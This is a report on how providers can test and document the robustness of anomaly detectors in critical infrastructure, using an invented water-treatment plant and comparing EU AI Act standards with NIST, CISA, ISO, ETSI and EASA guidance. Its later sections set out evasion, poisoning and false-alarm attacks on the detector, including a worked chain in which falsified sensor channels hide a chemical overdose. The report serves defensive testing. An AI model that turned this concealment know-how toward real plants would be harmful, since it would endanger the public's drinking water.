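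Clause 11 is about verification and testing, and its headings are available in a free sample. They cover when in the life cycle to test, resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers. The part on adversarial testing has subheadings on identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and making assumptions about what the attacker knows. The clause ends with acceptance criteria.

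Clause 12 covers documentation of the relevant circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks; technical measures and testing; and the instructions for use. The provider of the water-plant detector could already organise its evidence under these headings. Under attacker knowledge, it would record what the testers knew when they designed the 40 adaptive attacks, such as the model, the threshold or the training data.

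The page numbers in the contents lists hint at how strict the requirements are, which the headings do not show. In both the European draft and the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the acceptance criteria start on the same page as clause 12, so they take up less than a page. That is probably too short for detailed pass marks for different kinds of AI system. According to its scope, the draft nevertheless provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, so these may be criteria for a provider's reasoning rather than numbers.

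### The companion standards

A published standard does not give a presumption of conformity straight away. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the Act, and only then submits it for citation in the Official Journal. The standards closest to robustness evidence are at very different stages:

- EN 18286, on quality management, is the first published standard written to support the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links it to Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The article already calls it harmonised, but a provider should look for the citation in the Official Journal before relying on it.
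- prEN 18228, on risk management, went to enquiry in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). DIN, Germany's standards body, marks its English edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), as withdrawn and gives no reason. This does not mean that the European draft has gone. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list published in Luxembourg in July, still has it under development.
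- prEN 18229-1, on logging, went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

The robustness standard is the furthest behind. An earlier plan, recorded in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 2: Accuracy and robustness*, covered accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2. By July 2026, the Luxembourg list showed Part 2 as a transparency standard, and no part on the list covered robustness. DIN now lists accuracy and robustness as separate projects, Part 4 and Part 5, both begun on 4 August 2026, but shows no draft of either.

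A later DIN entry lists a draft of prEN 18229-2, dated January 2027, under the title "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the same abstract under the title "Transparency", so DIN has probably kept the old title by mistake. Anyone looking for robustness requirements should check the draft's contents before ordering it. A non-binding guide to robustness from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, also refers readers to Part 2 for accuracy and robustness, but that reference appears to be out of date.

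The robustness standard could easily arrive after the high-risk duties begin to apply on 2 December 2027. The project started 16 months before that date. In that time JTC 21 has to write a draft and take it through enquiry, and the Commission can review the text only once it is published. The committee has missed earlier deadlines by wide margins. CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request in May 2023 with a deadline of 30 April 2025, and the iTeh catalogue shows the logging draft reaching enquiry more than 15 months after its due date.

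CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced a small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts and set a target of making the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. That target looks unrealistic for a robustness project that began only in August.

Providers do not have to wait for harmonised standards, because using them is voluntary. Under Annex IV, a provider that applies none must describe in detail how its system meets the requirements, including any other standards or specifications it has used. The provider of the water-plant detector should expect to write this description for robustness and to defend its own choice of fault tests.

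### Is "appropriate" too vague to test?

Tamponi and colleagues object that Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness but provides no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. The Act's drafters partly recognised this gap, since Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until these exist, two providers could test the same detector in different ways and both call its robustness appropriate.

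Tamponi and colleagues begin with the common idea that a robust model responds to small changes in its input with small changes in its output. They then ask what counts as small, which changes matter, which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and how stable it has to be. The answers depend on the system and its use, so a general definition of robustness isn't enough.

An anomaly detector's detection rate and false-positive rate should stay stable, but its score need not. A small change in one reading may be the only sign of an attack, and a detector whose score barely moved would miss it. That detector would still look robust under the common idea that small changes in input should barely change the output, so this idea can be wrong for anomaly detectors.

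Tamponi and colleagues therefore split the question into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". For the water plant, the first could be the detection rate by attack episode at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the second could be an attacker who knows the model and can falsify five of the 50 channels. A tester can check a claim that specifies both. They say the relevant tests depend on the use case, the data and the type of model.

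They support this by comparing two published studies of medical image classifiers that used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease. One study, on kidney cancer, tested its classifier against six adversarial attacks at three strengths each. The other, on tuberculosis, trained its classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in China and tested it on American ones. Each test seems reasonable for its purpose, but neither would have revealed the weakness that the other was designed to find. The comparison shows convincingly that tests have to differ, but not that a standard can specify the right test for each use, because the researchers in both studies chose their tests without one.

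Existing standards are of limited help. CEN and CENELEC have adopted the first part of the international series ISO/IEC 24029, a technical report that gives an overview of ways to assess neural networks. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no tester could verify. Part 3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, is in draft and covers statistical methods, again for neural networks. It would not cover detectors based on principal component analysis, which are common in industry.

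*Lost in Vagueness* proposes general standards that set shared principles and terms, and standards for each domain that list the disturbances that matter there, with their causes and suitable countermeasures. The European standards organisations would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks. Providers could add new methods and share their experience, so the guidance could change faster than a formal standard. The repository would also help providers find suitable regulatory sandboxes, supervised environments for testing systems under realistic conditions.

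Engineers know many of the ways a flow meter can fail, so a standard for water treatment could list them and describe how to simulate each one. Such a list would probably help with faults, but it works less well against attackers, who can read it and choose an attack that isn't on it. Tamponi and colleagues call for an exhaustive taxonomy of disturbances, but they accept that nobody can realistically identify every risk. For attacks, a domain standard would do better to treat the list as a minimum and also require testers who know the detector to search for weaknesses.

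The plan also requires many more standards, and the general ones are already late. The repository would need fewer resources, but providers' contributions to it would be informative only, so following them would not give a presumption of conformity.

There are good reasons to let pass marks depend on context. Two water plants might use the same detector, but only one has a mechanical device that limits the chemical dose. A missed attack on the dosing line would do much less harm at that plant, so a lower detection rate may be acceptable there. A single legal minimum would be too strict for one plant or too lenient for the other. It would also mean little without a fixed set of attacks, since a provider could reach a 90% detection rate by staging easy ones.

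Tamponi and colleagues agree that tolerances should depend on where and how people use a system. The disagreement is over how much a standard should constrain the provider's choice. They report that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, wants few general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary, but also expects the general ones to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues doubt that standards can achieve both. In its formal request to CEN and CENELEC, the Commission comes closer to their position. It asks for verifiable specifications and, where a standard can't cover every purpose, at least a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them.

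A standard can make "appropriate" much easier to test without prescribing a numerical pass mark. It could require the provider to state the attacker model and the alarm budget, set pass marks before testing, include adaptive attacks in the tests, and justify each pass mark by the harm a missed attack or a false alarm could do. An assessor could then reject a file that lacked any of these. The assessor would still have to judge whether catching 55% of adaptive attacks is enough, and for the water plant that depends heavily on whether anything else would stop an overdose.

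## What NIST, ISO, ETSI and sector guidance ask for

General technical guidance also does not specify what share of adaptive attacks a detector must catch, so an assessor still has to decide whether 55% is enough. Most of this guidance is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. It is still useful because a provider with no harmonised standard to follow has to describe the other specifications it applied, and a US water company has little else to hold a vendor to.

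### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released in January 2023, is general advice for organisations that build or use AI. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page describes it as voluntary and notes that version 1.0 is under revision. The framework divides the work into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Measure covers testing, and three of its numbered outcomes bear directly on robustness:

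- **Measure 2.5, reliability.** The organisation demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results generalise beyond the conditions in which it developed the system.
- **Measure 2.6, safety.** The organisation demonstrates that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly beyond its "knowledge limits". Safety metrics should reflect robustness, real-time monitoring and response times when the system fails.
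- **Measure 2.7, security.** The organisation evaluates and documents security and resilience.

For the invented water plant, Measure 2.5 would mean recording which conditions the training data covered. If all the normal data came from months when the plant drew river water, the 0.1% false-positive rate might not hold when the plant switches to a reservoir.

Measure 2.6 is harder to apply to an anomaly detector than to most AI systems, because unfamiliar readings set off its alarm. The water-plant detector therefore fails safely in unfamiliar conditions only if stopping the dosing pump is safe. The developer can't establish that by testing the model alone. Someone who understands the treatment process has to work out how long the water stays safe without the chemical.

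Measure 2.7 is the weakest of these outcomes as a guide to testing. A provider who had staged only the 60 attacks that were not designed to evade the detector could claim to have evaluated and documented the detector's security. The copy of NIST's companion Playbook on myctrl.tools suggests red-team exercises and security test metrics for this outcome, but NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as they like. A provider looking for particular attacks to test would need the separate taxonomy from NIST (2025).

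In other parts of Measure, NIST asks for more than many test reports contain. It wants performance assessments to include measures of uncertainty, so "54 of 60" would be incomplete on its own. It also asks that regular assessments involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. The people who adapt attacks to the water-plant detector could therefore work for its vendor, as long as they did not build it.

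Organisations following Measure 1.1 should document the risks they will not or cannot measure. This is useful for detectors because some attacks take too long to stage. Testers with two weeks, for example, could not run a poisoning attack that unfolds over a year of retraining. The provider should report that attack as an untested risk, since a reader might otherwise assume that the 100 staged attacks covered everything important.

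Like the AI Act, the framework does not set a pass mark. NIST does not prescribe risk tolerance, and says organisations should define a reasonable tolerance where no established guidelines exist. It also says development and deployment should stop safely when a system presents unacceptable risks, but the organisation usually decides which risks are unacceptable.

One passage in NIST's guidance could mislead the developer of an industrial detector. NIST suggests that systems may call for lower initial priority if they interact only with other computer systems and learn from non-sensitive data, such as data from the physical environment. The water-plant detector partly fits that description, since it learns from sensor readings and can send a command to a pump. But NIST adds that such systems can still have later effects on safety, as this one plainly does when the pump doses drinking water.

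### NIST's unfinished guidance for infrastructure

NIST is preparing a version of the framework, called a profile, for critical infrastructure. So far it has published an outline of its plans. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) gives examples of AI systems that the profile might cover, including one very close to the water-plant detector: a plant monitoring system hardened against adversarial input and monitored for changes outside "verified regions of validity".

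That example calls for two kinds of evidence. The hardening needs tests with adaptive attacks, and the region of validity needs a written operating domain and a way to detect when the plant leaves it. Sheh and Stanley also say that the profile will emphasise adversarial robustness throughout the life cycle and address infrastructure's need for deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. A frozen detector based on principal component analysis is deterministic in the simple sense that the same readings always produce the same score, whereas one that retrains every month may score the same readings differently from one month to the next.

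The concept note sets no requirements, and the profile does not exist yet, so no vendor can truthfully claim to comply with it. A buyer can still use the note to write questions for vendors, such as how the detector recognises that the plant has left its region of validity.

NIST is also revising SP 800-82, its guide to securing operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened the process in January, with public comments due by 23 February. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that NIST is considering updated guidance on behavioural anomaly detection, AI and machine learning. The revised guide could become NIST's most relevant document for industrial detectors.

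NIST has covered anomaly detection before, mainly as a way to protect other systems. Its 2018 draft report on behavioural anomaly detection in manufacturing described how the technique could help companies catch cyberattacks and related abnormal conditions. A plant deciding whether to buy a detector needs that kind of advice, and it also needs to know how to test whether an attacker can defeat the detector after installation. The revised SP 800-82 would be a sensible place for guidance on such testing, but the call for comments does not commit NIST to including it.

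A third project, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), concerns evaluation in general. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft was open for comment until 6 October and, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. The approach suits detectors because plants differ so much, but vendors who design their own evaluations may produce results that a buyer can't compare.

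Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. Later drafts of guidance on anomaly detectors, including simple statistical ones, may therefore appear under "SI", so it helps to search for both terms.

### The joint guidance for operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most useful of these documents for the water plant. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, in collaboration with two other US bodies and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary guidance for infrastructure owners and operators.

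The guidance concentrates on machine learning, large language models and AI agents, but the agencies say that operators may also apply it to traditional statistical models. A vendor therefore cannot dismiss it just because a detector uses a statistical method such as principal component analysis. The agencies list anomaly detection as an example of AI in industrial controllers and also recommend it for monitoring other AI systems.

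The guidance has four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Operators should learn how AI can fail, who is responsible for each stage of its life cycle, and how staff can check its output.
2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** They should ask whether AI is the right tool, protect the data it uses, and find out what vendors have built into their products.
3. **Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.** They should assign responsibilities, test the system and check which rules apply.
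4. **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** They should monitor the system, keep people involved in important decisions and plan for its failure.

Under the second principle, the agencies tell operators to consider whether an established technology would be enough before choosing a more complex one. For the dosing line, a fixed upper limit on pump speed might catch the crudest overdoses. Operators would then have to justify the detector by its performance on attacks that stay within the limit, and a high detection rate on crude overdoses would be weak evidence that the detector is needed.

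The agencies illustrate this principle with a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The assessment sets targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness, and it limits how much network bandwidth the data may use. For errors, though, it requires only that false alarms be "rare" and that failure detection be reliable. A buyer could not reject a system on those terms, because the vendor could call almost any rate rare. The water plant would do better to write its alarm budget of 0.1% into the contract, along with the minimum detection rate for each kind of attack.

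#### Testing before production

CISA and its partners advise operators to start testing an AI system on infrastructure built for that purpose, where crude simulations allow quick changes. Operators can then move to more realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop, which connects real control equipment to a simulated process. The AI system should go into production for further tests only after sufficient testing on these more realistic systems.

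This order matters for detectors because recorded data cannot respond to an attack. Suppose a tester takes a recording of normal operation and lowers the flow readings to imitate a false sensor. In a real plant, the controller would respond to the low readings by speeding up the pump, which would change other channels. The recording lacks those changes, so the detector might catch an attack in the recording that it would miss in the plant, or the reverse. A real controller connected to a simulated dosing line would reproduce much more of the reaction without endangering drinking water.

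The agencies do not say how many attacks to stage or what "sufficient" testing means, and their chapter on testing doesn't mention adaptive attacks. Later, in an example of how to monitor a predictive-maintenance system, they recommend regular red-team exercises to find vulnerabilities and test resilience. They also tell operators to keep threat models up to date with AI-specific attacks such as adversarial inputs and data poisoning. An operator could assemble a good test plan from these passages, but a vendor who read only the chapter on testing could omit attacks from its tests.

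#### Operator oversight

The agencies want operators to know when an AI system is likely to fail, including how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true ones. The invented detector raises about three false alarms a day, or more than 1,000 a year. If one real attack occurred in that year and the detector caught it, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. Operators who learned this only from experience might well stop investigating alarms.

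CISA lists this danger among the risks of AI in OT, warning that false alarms distract operators, add to their mental load and can lead to further mistakes. Staff who trust the AI too much may also miss a problem because the AI missed it, or forget how to run the equipment by hand. The agencies recommend training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as alternative sensors or their own senses. At the water plant, a hand-held test of the treated water would be better evidence than a second flow meter on the same network, because an attacker might also control that meter.

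The agencies tell operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Under the water plant's alarm budget, if every alarm stopped the dosing pump, false alarms alone would stop it about three times a day.

Requiring an operator to confirm each stop would prevent most of these interruptions, but an overdose would continue while the operator decided. The plant could instead use two thresholds, a lower one that alerts the operator and a much higher one that stops the pump at once. The provider would then need to report results for each threshold. The invented detector caught 54 of the 60 attacks using a single threshold, and fewer of those attacks would probably have scored high enough to stop the pump.

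#### Fallback to non-AI systems

CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance falls below a required level. They also recommend failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual control. They advise operators to update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the AI's new failure states and how to bypass or replace it.

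This advice is hard to follow for a detector because operators usually cannot count its most serious failures, which are missed attacks. Nobody knows about an attack that raised no alarm and caused no obvious damage, whereas operators can count false alarms and missing channels as they occur. A fallback threshold based on the detection rate would therefore need regular tests, such as running a stored set of attacks through the detector each week. Between tests, the plant would have to rely on indirect signs, such as a sudden rise in false alarms or a channel that has stopped reporting.

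An attacker could also trigger those signs deliberately. If 15 alarms in a day caused the plant to switch the detector off, someone who could falsify one sensor might provoke 15 alarms and then begin the real attack. The guidance does not discuss this. As precautions, the plant could treat a fallback as a possible security incident and make sure that whatever replaces the detector, such as a mechanical dose limit and hourly hand tests, can protect the water without it. Testers should include the fallback in at least some of their attack episodes.

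The agencies recommend continuously refining AI models with new OT data to reduce errors, and they separately name data poisoning as a threat. Kravchik and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit routine retraining, so a plant that retrains without strictly checking the new data could increase its risk of poisoning.

### ISO/IEC 24029 and ETSI EN 304 223

The ISO/IEC 24029 series is narrower and more mathematical. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, wrote this voluntary series for people who assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 gives an overview. Part 2, published in 2023, explains how to select and apply formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Part 3, a draft, covers statistical methods.

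To use Part 2, a provider has to decide which property to prove. The provider might try to prove that an attacker who can falsify five of the 50 channels, within their normal ranges, cannot lower a particular overdose's score below the threshold. Stability under small changes, a common choice for image classifiers, is the wrong property for a detector's score.

Such a proof would be stronger than any number of staged attacks of that kind, but it would cover only the overdose and the channels named in it. It would also leave out parts of the system outside the network, such as any rule that delays an alarm until the score has stayed high for some time. The series offers methods of assessment, so the user still has to choose the property and decide what result is good enough. Part 3 could help a provider whose network is too large or complicated for a proof.

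EN 304 223, a voluntary European standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems from design to retirement. It grew out of an earlier specification, TS 104 223. Following it does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. For that, the Commission turned to CEN and CENELEC and their draft standard, prEN 18282.

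ETSI's baseline is mostly about how developers and operators work, including threat modelling, protection of data and models, security testing before release, and renewed testing after major updates. These are sensible requirements for a detector's vendor, and renewed testing is particularly important for a detector that the plant retrains. Because the baseline applies to all AI systems, it cannot set the share of attacks on a dosing line that a detector should catch.

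CISA and its partners list TS 104 223 among the leading technical standards for securing AI. They also warn that current AI standards are broadly aligned with ordinary IT, and advise operators to check whether a standard suits their industrial setting. Taking a suspect server offline is often safe in an office network, but taking the water-plant detector offline removes a safeguard, and may stop the pump if engineers wired it to shut down when the detector's signal disappears.

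### Aviation's approach

Aviation regulators approve equipment before anyone flies with it, so they need evidence about machine learning that an outsider can assess. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second edition of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper is non-binding guidance for applicants, but it shows what a safety regulator asks for before approving a system.

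EASA sorts applications by how much the AI does on its own, from assisting a person to advanced automation. The paper covers the lower levels. By analogy, a detector that only warned the water plant's operators would face fewer demands than one that could stop the pump. EASA's central idea is learning assurance, the planned steps an applicant takes to show that errors in the data and the training process have not made the model unfit for use.

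An applicant first defines the operational design domain, EASA's near-equivalent of the operating domain. The applicant must then show that the data cover that domain and that the trained model is stable within it, and must test the model's robustness in adverse conditions. In a separate part of the assessment, on information security, the applicant looks for threats that could affect safety.

The water plant could use this approach even though aviation rules don't apply to it. Its provider would list the permitted range of each channel, the sources of raw water, the seasons and the maintenance modes, then show how many hours of training and test data came from each combination, which would make gaps easy to see. If the plant had never recorded normal operation with one filter out of service, the provider could collect more data or exclude that mode from the claim.

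EASA's guidance suits a frozen model much better than one that keeps learning in service, which the 2024 paper excludes. This seriously limits its use for detectors that operators retrain to cope with drift. An aviation applicant would have to treat a retrained detector as a changed product and show that the earlier evidence still applied.

### Comparing the guidance

Three of these documents are addressed to organisations that run AI in American or allied infrastructure, and the table compares their recommendations. Entries for NIST's framework refer to its Measure function unless otherwise noted.

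| Question | NIST, AI framework (2023) | CISA, joint OT guidance (2025) | Sheh and Stanley, profile outline (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model? | Not specified | Partly: update threat models with AI-specific attacks | Not specified |
| Adversarial testing? | Not specified; evaluate and document security | Yes, as regular red teaming in a monitoring example | No test specified; the profile will emphasise adversarial robustness |
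| Numerical threshold? | No; the organisation sets its own tolerance | None for detection or false alarms; operators set fallback thresholds | No |
| Stated uncertainty? | Yes, with performance assessments | No; operators should know the expected false positives and negatives | Not specified |
| Independent test? | Partly: involve independent assessors or internal experts outside the front-line development team | No; obtain or conduct regular security audits | Not specified |
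| Retesting after change? | Regular testing in operation; change management comes under Manage | Regular validation, with no list of changes that require a retest | Not specified |

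## Stating the claim and the attacker it assumes

General guidance rarely specifies an attacker model, so the provider has to write one. Without one, nobody can test a claim that a detector is robust. If a tester stages an attack that the detector misses, the provider can reply that no real attacker could have done it. But if the tester may do anything, the claim will always fail, because someone who can rewrite the detection threshold can defeat any detector. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that claims about defences for machine-learning models are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute when they come without an attacker model.

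### A claim that a test could refute

A testable claim needs seven entries, which fit into one sentence:

> Version *version* of the detector, working in *operating domain* with a false-positive rate of at most *alarm budget*, reaches a *measure* of at least *required level* against *attacker model*, with *confidence*.

| Entry | What to write | Invented water-plant detector |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model, the threshold and any rule that delays an alarm | Version 3.2, with its threshold fixed |
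| Operating domain | The conditions covered, and those left out | River water, flow at 40–100% of capacity, all 50 channels reporting; not start-up or filter maintenance |
| Attacker model | A reference to the written model | Attacker A, who knows the detector and can falsify five channels |
| Alarm budget | The highest acceptable false-positive rate | 0.1% of normal samples |
| Measure | What the testers count, and when they stop counting | Share of attack episodes that raise an alarm before the episode ends |
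| Required level | The pass mark, set before testing | 70% |
| Confidence | How strong the evidence must be that the true rate reaches the required level | 95% |

The detector fails this test because it caught only 22 of the 40 adaptive attacks, or 55%. No method of accounting for uncertainty would make that result evidence that the true rate is at least 70%.

The 60 attacks not designed to evade the detector need a separate claim, with a different attacker model and required level. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across attacker models. Pooling results across attacker models is no better. The water-plant detector caught 76 of 100 attacks overall, but that figure doesn't describe any particular attacker and would change if the testers staged more of the easy attacks.

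The attacker model also limits what counts as a refutation. Evading the detector by falsifying 20 channels does not refute a claim about five channels. Carlini and colleagues would still consider that result important, because it may show that the claim has little practical use.

### Goal, knowledge and access

In the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive AI by stage and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The stage is either training, when the attacker can poison the detector, or deployment, when they can evade it or provoke false alarms.

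The taxonomy has three kinds of attacker goal. An integrity violation makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as no alarm during an overdose. An availability breakdown disrupts the system's service. A privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its training data. For a plant detector, this mainly helps the attacker prepare for evasion, since they can practice on a stolen copy of the model.

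*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) recommends describing the attacker's goal in terms of the whole system, because real attackers want more than to evade a model. At the water plant, the goal could be to double the chemical dose for an hour without raising an alarm. The provider should also consider attackers who want to cause a false alarm, because one at the plant can stop disinfection. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues note that the owner of a malware detector may not mind if an attacker makes a harmless program look malicious.

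An attacker may know neither the process nor the detector, only the process, or both. Someone who knows neither might use a stolen password to run the dosing pump at full speed. A former operator would know that pump speed and dosing flow must agree, and could falsify both without having heard of the detector. Someone with a copy of the model and its threshold could calculate the score of each planned attack in advance.

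In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues call an attacker with little or no knowledge of the machine-learning system black-box, one with full knowledge white-box, and anyone in between gray-box. The former operator is therefore a black-box attacker despite knowing the plant well. Researchers also use these terms inconsistently. *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a study of attacks on machine-learning models in power grids and water treatment, assumes a black-box attacker who has historical data resembling the training data. Under NIST's definitions, that attacker is probably gray-box. It is safer to list what the attacker knows about the process, the type of model, its parameters, the threshold and the training data.

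Access comes next. The taxonomy has six capabilities, which the provider can translate into the plant's terms:

| Capability in the taxonomy | Form in the water plant | Does Attacker A have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing data control | Falsifying live readings | Yes, on five named channels |
| Query access | Feeding readings to a copy of the detector to see whether it raises an alarm | Yes, without limit |
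| Training data control | Shifting the readings that the plant uses for retraining | No |
| Model control | Changing the stored model or threshold | No |
| Source code control | Altering a software library that the vendor uses | No |
| Label limit (whether the attacker controls labels) | Marking a real alarm as false, so that its data enter the training set | No |

Each "no" in the table is an assumption that the plant must enforce by other means, such as strict control over who can log in to the detector's server. A plant that retrains its detector would need a separate claim about poisoning.

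None of the six capabilities quite describes an attacker who sends the pump a real command. The command changes the plant itself, and the readings that follow are true. An attacker model for industrial equipment therefore needs an extra entry for commands. Attacker A cannot send commands but can falsify readings that the controller responds to.

The provider should also separate the channels an attacker can see from those the attacker can change. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can neither see nor change readings from sensors the attacker does not control. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) considers attackers who intercept part of the traffic between a plant's controllers and its supervisory system, and distinguishes them by the data they have collected, the channels they can reach and their knowledge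 of the model. Attacker A can see all 50 channels, which makes the test harder because A can choose false values for five channels that agree with the true values of the other 45.

### Why small perturbations are a poor limit for plant data

The attacker model also has to limit how far the attacker can change each reading. Researchers who study image classifiers usually allow only small changes. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the attack counts only if

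D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where D is a measure of distance and ε is a small number. A common choice for D is the largest change to any single pixel. Carlini and colleagues explain the reasoning: a small change should not alter what the image really shows, so it should not alter the classifier's answer either.

This limit suits plant data badly because, unlike pixels, which share one scale, channels measure different things in different units. In the simulated chemical plant that Blakely used, the maximum rate at which each channel could change ranged from 0.053 to 275.67 units per second, a factor of 5,201. A single ε would be very large for some channels and negligible for others. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation removes the units, but this still does not show which changes an attacker could make or which would do harm.

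Physics also ties the channels together. Li and colleagues give the example of a water main with two branches and a meter on each pipe, where the reading on the main must exceed the sum of the branches. An automatic error check would reject readings that break this rule. With some invented flows:

| | Main | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Largest change | Passes the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 100 | 60 | 38 | None | Yes |
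| Small falsification | 100 | 60 | 41 | 3 | No |
| Large falsification | 150 | 90 | 57 | 50 | Yes |

The check detects a change of 3 but misses a change of 50. A detector can also classify a large change as normal, as in a replay attack.

Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-change limit is a poor match for real threats, but defend it as a useful exercise because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. That inference is weaker for plants, where a detector might fail a small-change test only on readings that the plant's error checks would have rejected. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar problem in two studies of network security, where attack methods designed for unconstrained data produced inputs that could not occur in practice.

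The provider can replace ε with limits taken from the plant. Attacker A must keep each false reading within its channel's normal range and rate of change, satisfy the physical relations that the controller checks, and compute each set of values within the 30 seconds between samples. Attacks can still succeed under similar limits, as Li and colleagues showed when theirs bypassed the models in both of their simulated systems despite physical constraints, access to only some sensors and a cap on search steps.

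### Choosing attacks by the harm they could do

These limits leave an enormous number of possible attacks, most of them harmless. Engineers can use a hazard analysis to choose among them. Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed one widely used method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and work back to the control actions that could cause them. An action can be unsafe because a controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. Security extensions such as STPA-SafeSec add compromised sensors and controllers to the possible causes.

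Blakely derived all nine attacks in the sodium-loop study from an analysis of this kind. For the invented water plant, one chain from hazard to test could be:

1. **Loss.** People fall ill from drinking the water.
2. **Hazard.** Water leaves the plant with too much of the treatment chemical in it.
3. **Unsafe control action.** The controller keeps the dosing pump running too fast.
4. **Cause.** An attacker falsifies the reading for the chemical's concentration so that it looks low, and the controller speeds up the pump.
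5. **Concealment.** The attacker also falsifies pump speed, dosing flow, line pressure and the level in the chemical tank, so that all four match an ordinary dose.
6. **Test.** Testers falsify these five channels on a real controller connected to a simulated dosing line, until the simulated dose reaches twice the safe limit. The episode ends when the overdosed water would reach the first customer.

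The provider can use this chain to state in the claim which five channels Attacker A can falsify and when an episode ends. An alarm raised after the water has reached people's homes would count as a miss.

The analysis should also cover the detector, because it can stop the pump. Stopping the pump when the water needs disinfectant is another unsafe control action, and it leads to a test in which the attacker tries to trigger a false alarm.

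Analysts can include only the causes they think of, and an attack derived from a hazard may still do no damage. Blakely kept the simulated attacks within limits for each channel but did not show that they would have affected the process. The water plant's testers should therefore confirm in simulation that each attack would cause an overdose if nothing stopped it. Otherwise, harmless attacks that are easy to catch could inflate the detection rate.

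### Should the attacker know the detector?

Attacker A knows the detector, and researchers disagree about whether a provider needs to assume this. Many research attacks calculate the most effective change to an input using the gradient of the model's output, which shows how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no real cases that involved such calculations.

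They also studied a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, it had left about 9,000 web pages for experts to check because its output was uncertain. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found techniques that had been known for decades. Vassilev and colleagues, describing the case, mention cropping, masking and blurring images.

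Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that cost should guide the attacker model. Attackers choose the cheapest method that works, so defenders should prepare first for the most likely attacks, and a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues similarly about network intrusion detectors, because outsiders cannot see a deployed model's gradients and these systems are not designed for outsiders to query.

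The phishing evidence is seriously limited because it covers only pages that left the detector uncertain, so a page that fooled the detector completely would not be in the sample. It may also be a poor guide to sabotage, because criminals send out phishing pages cheaply and in bulk, while someone who wants to poison a town's water might spend months on a single attack. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

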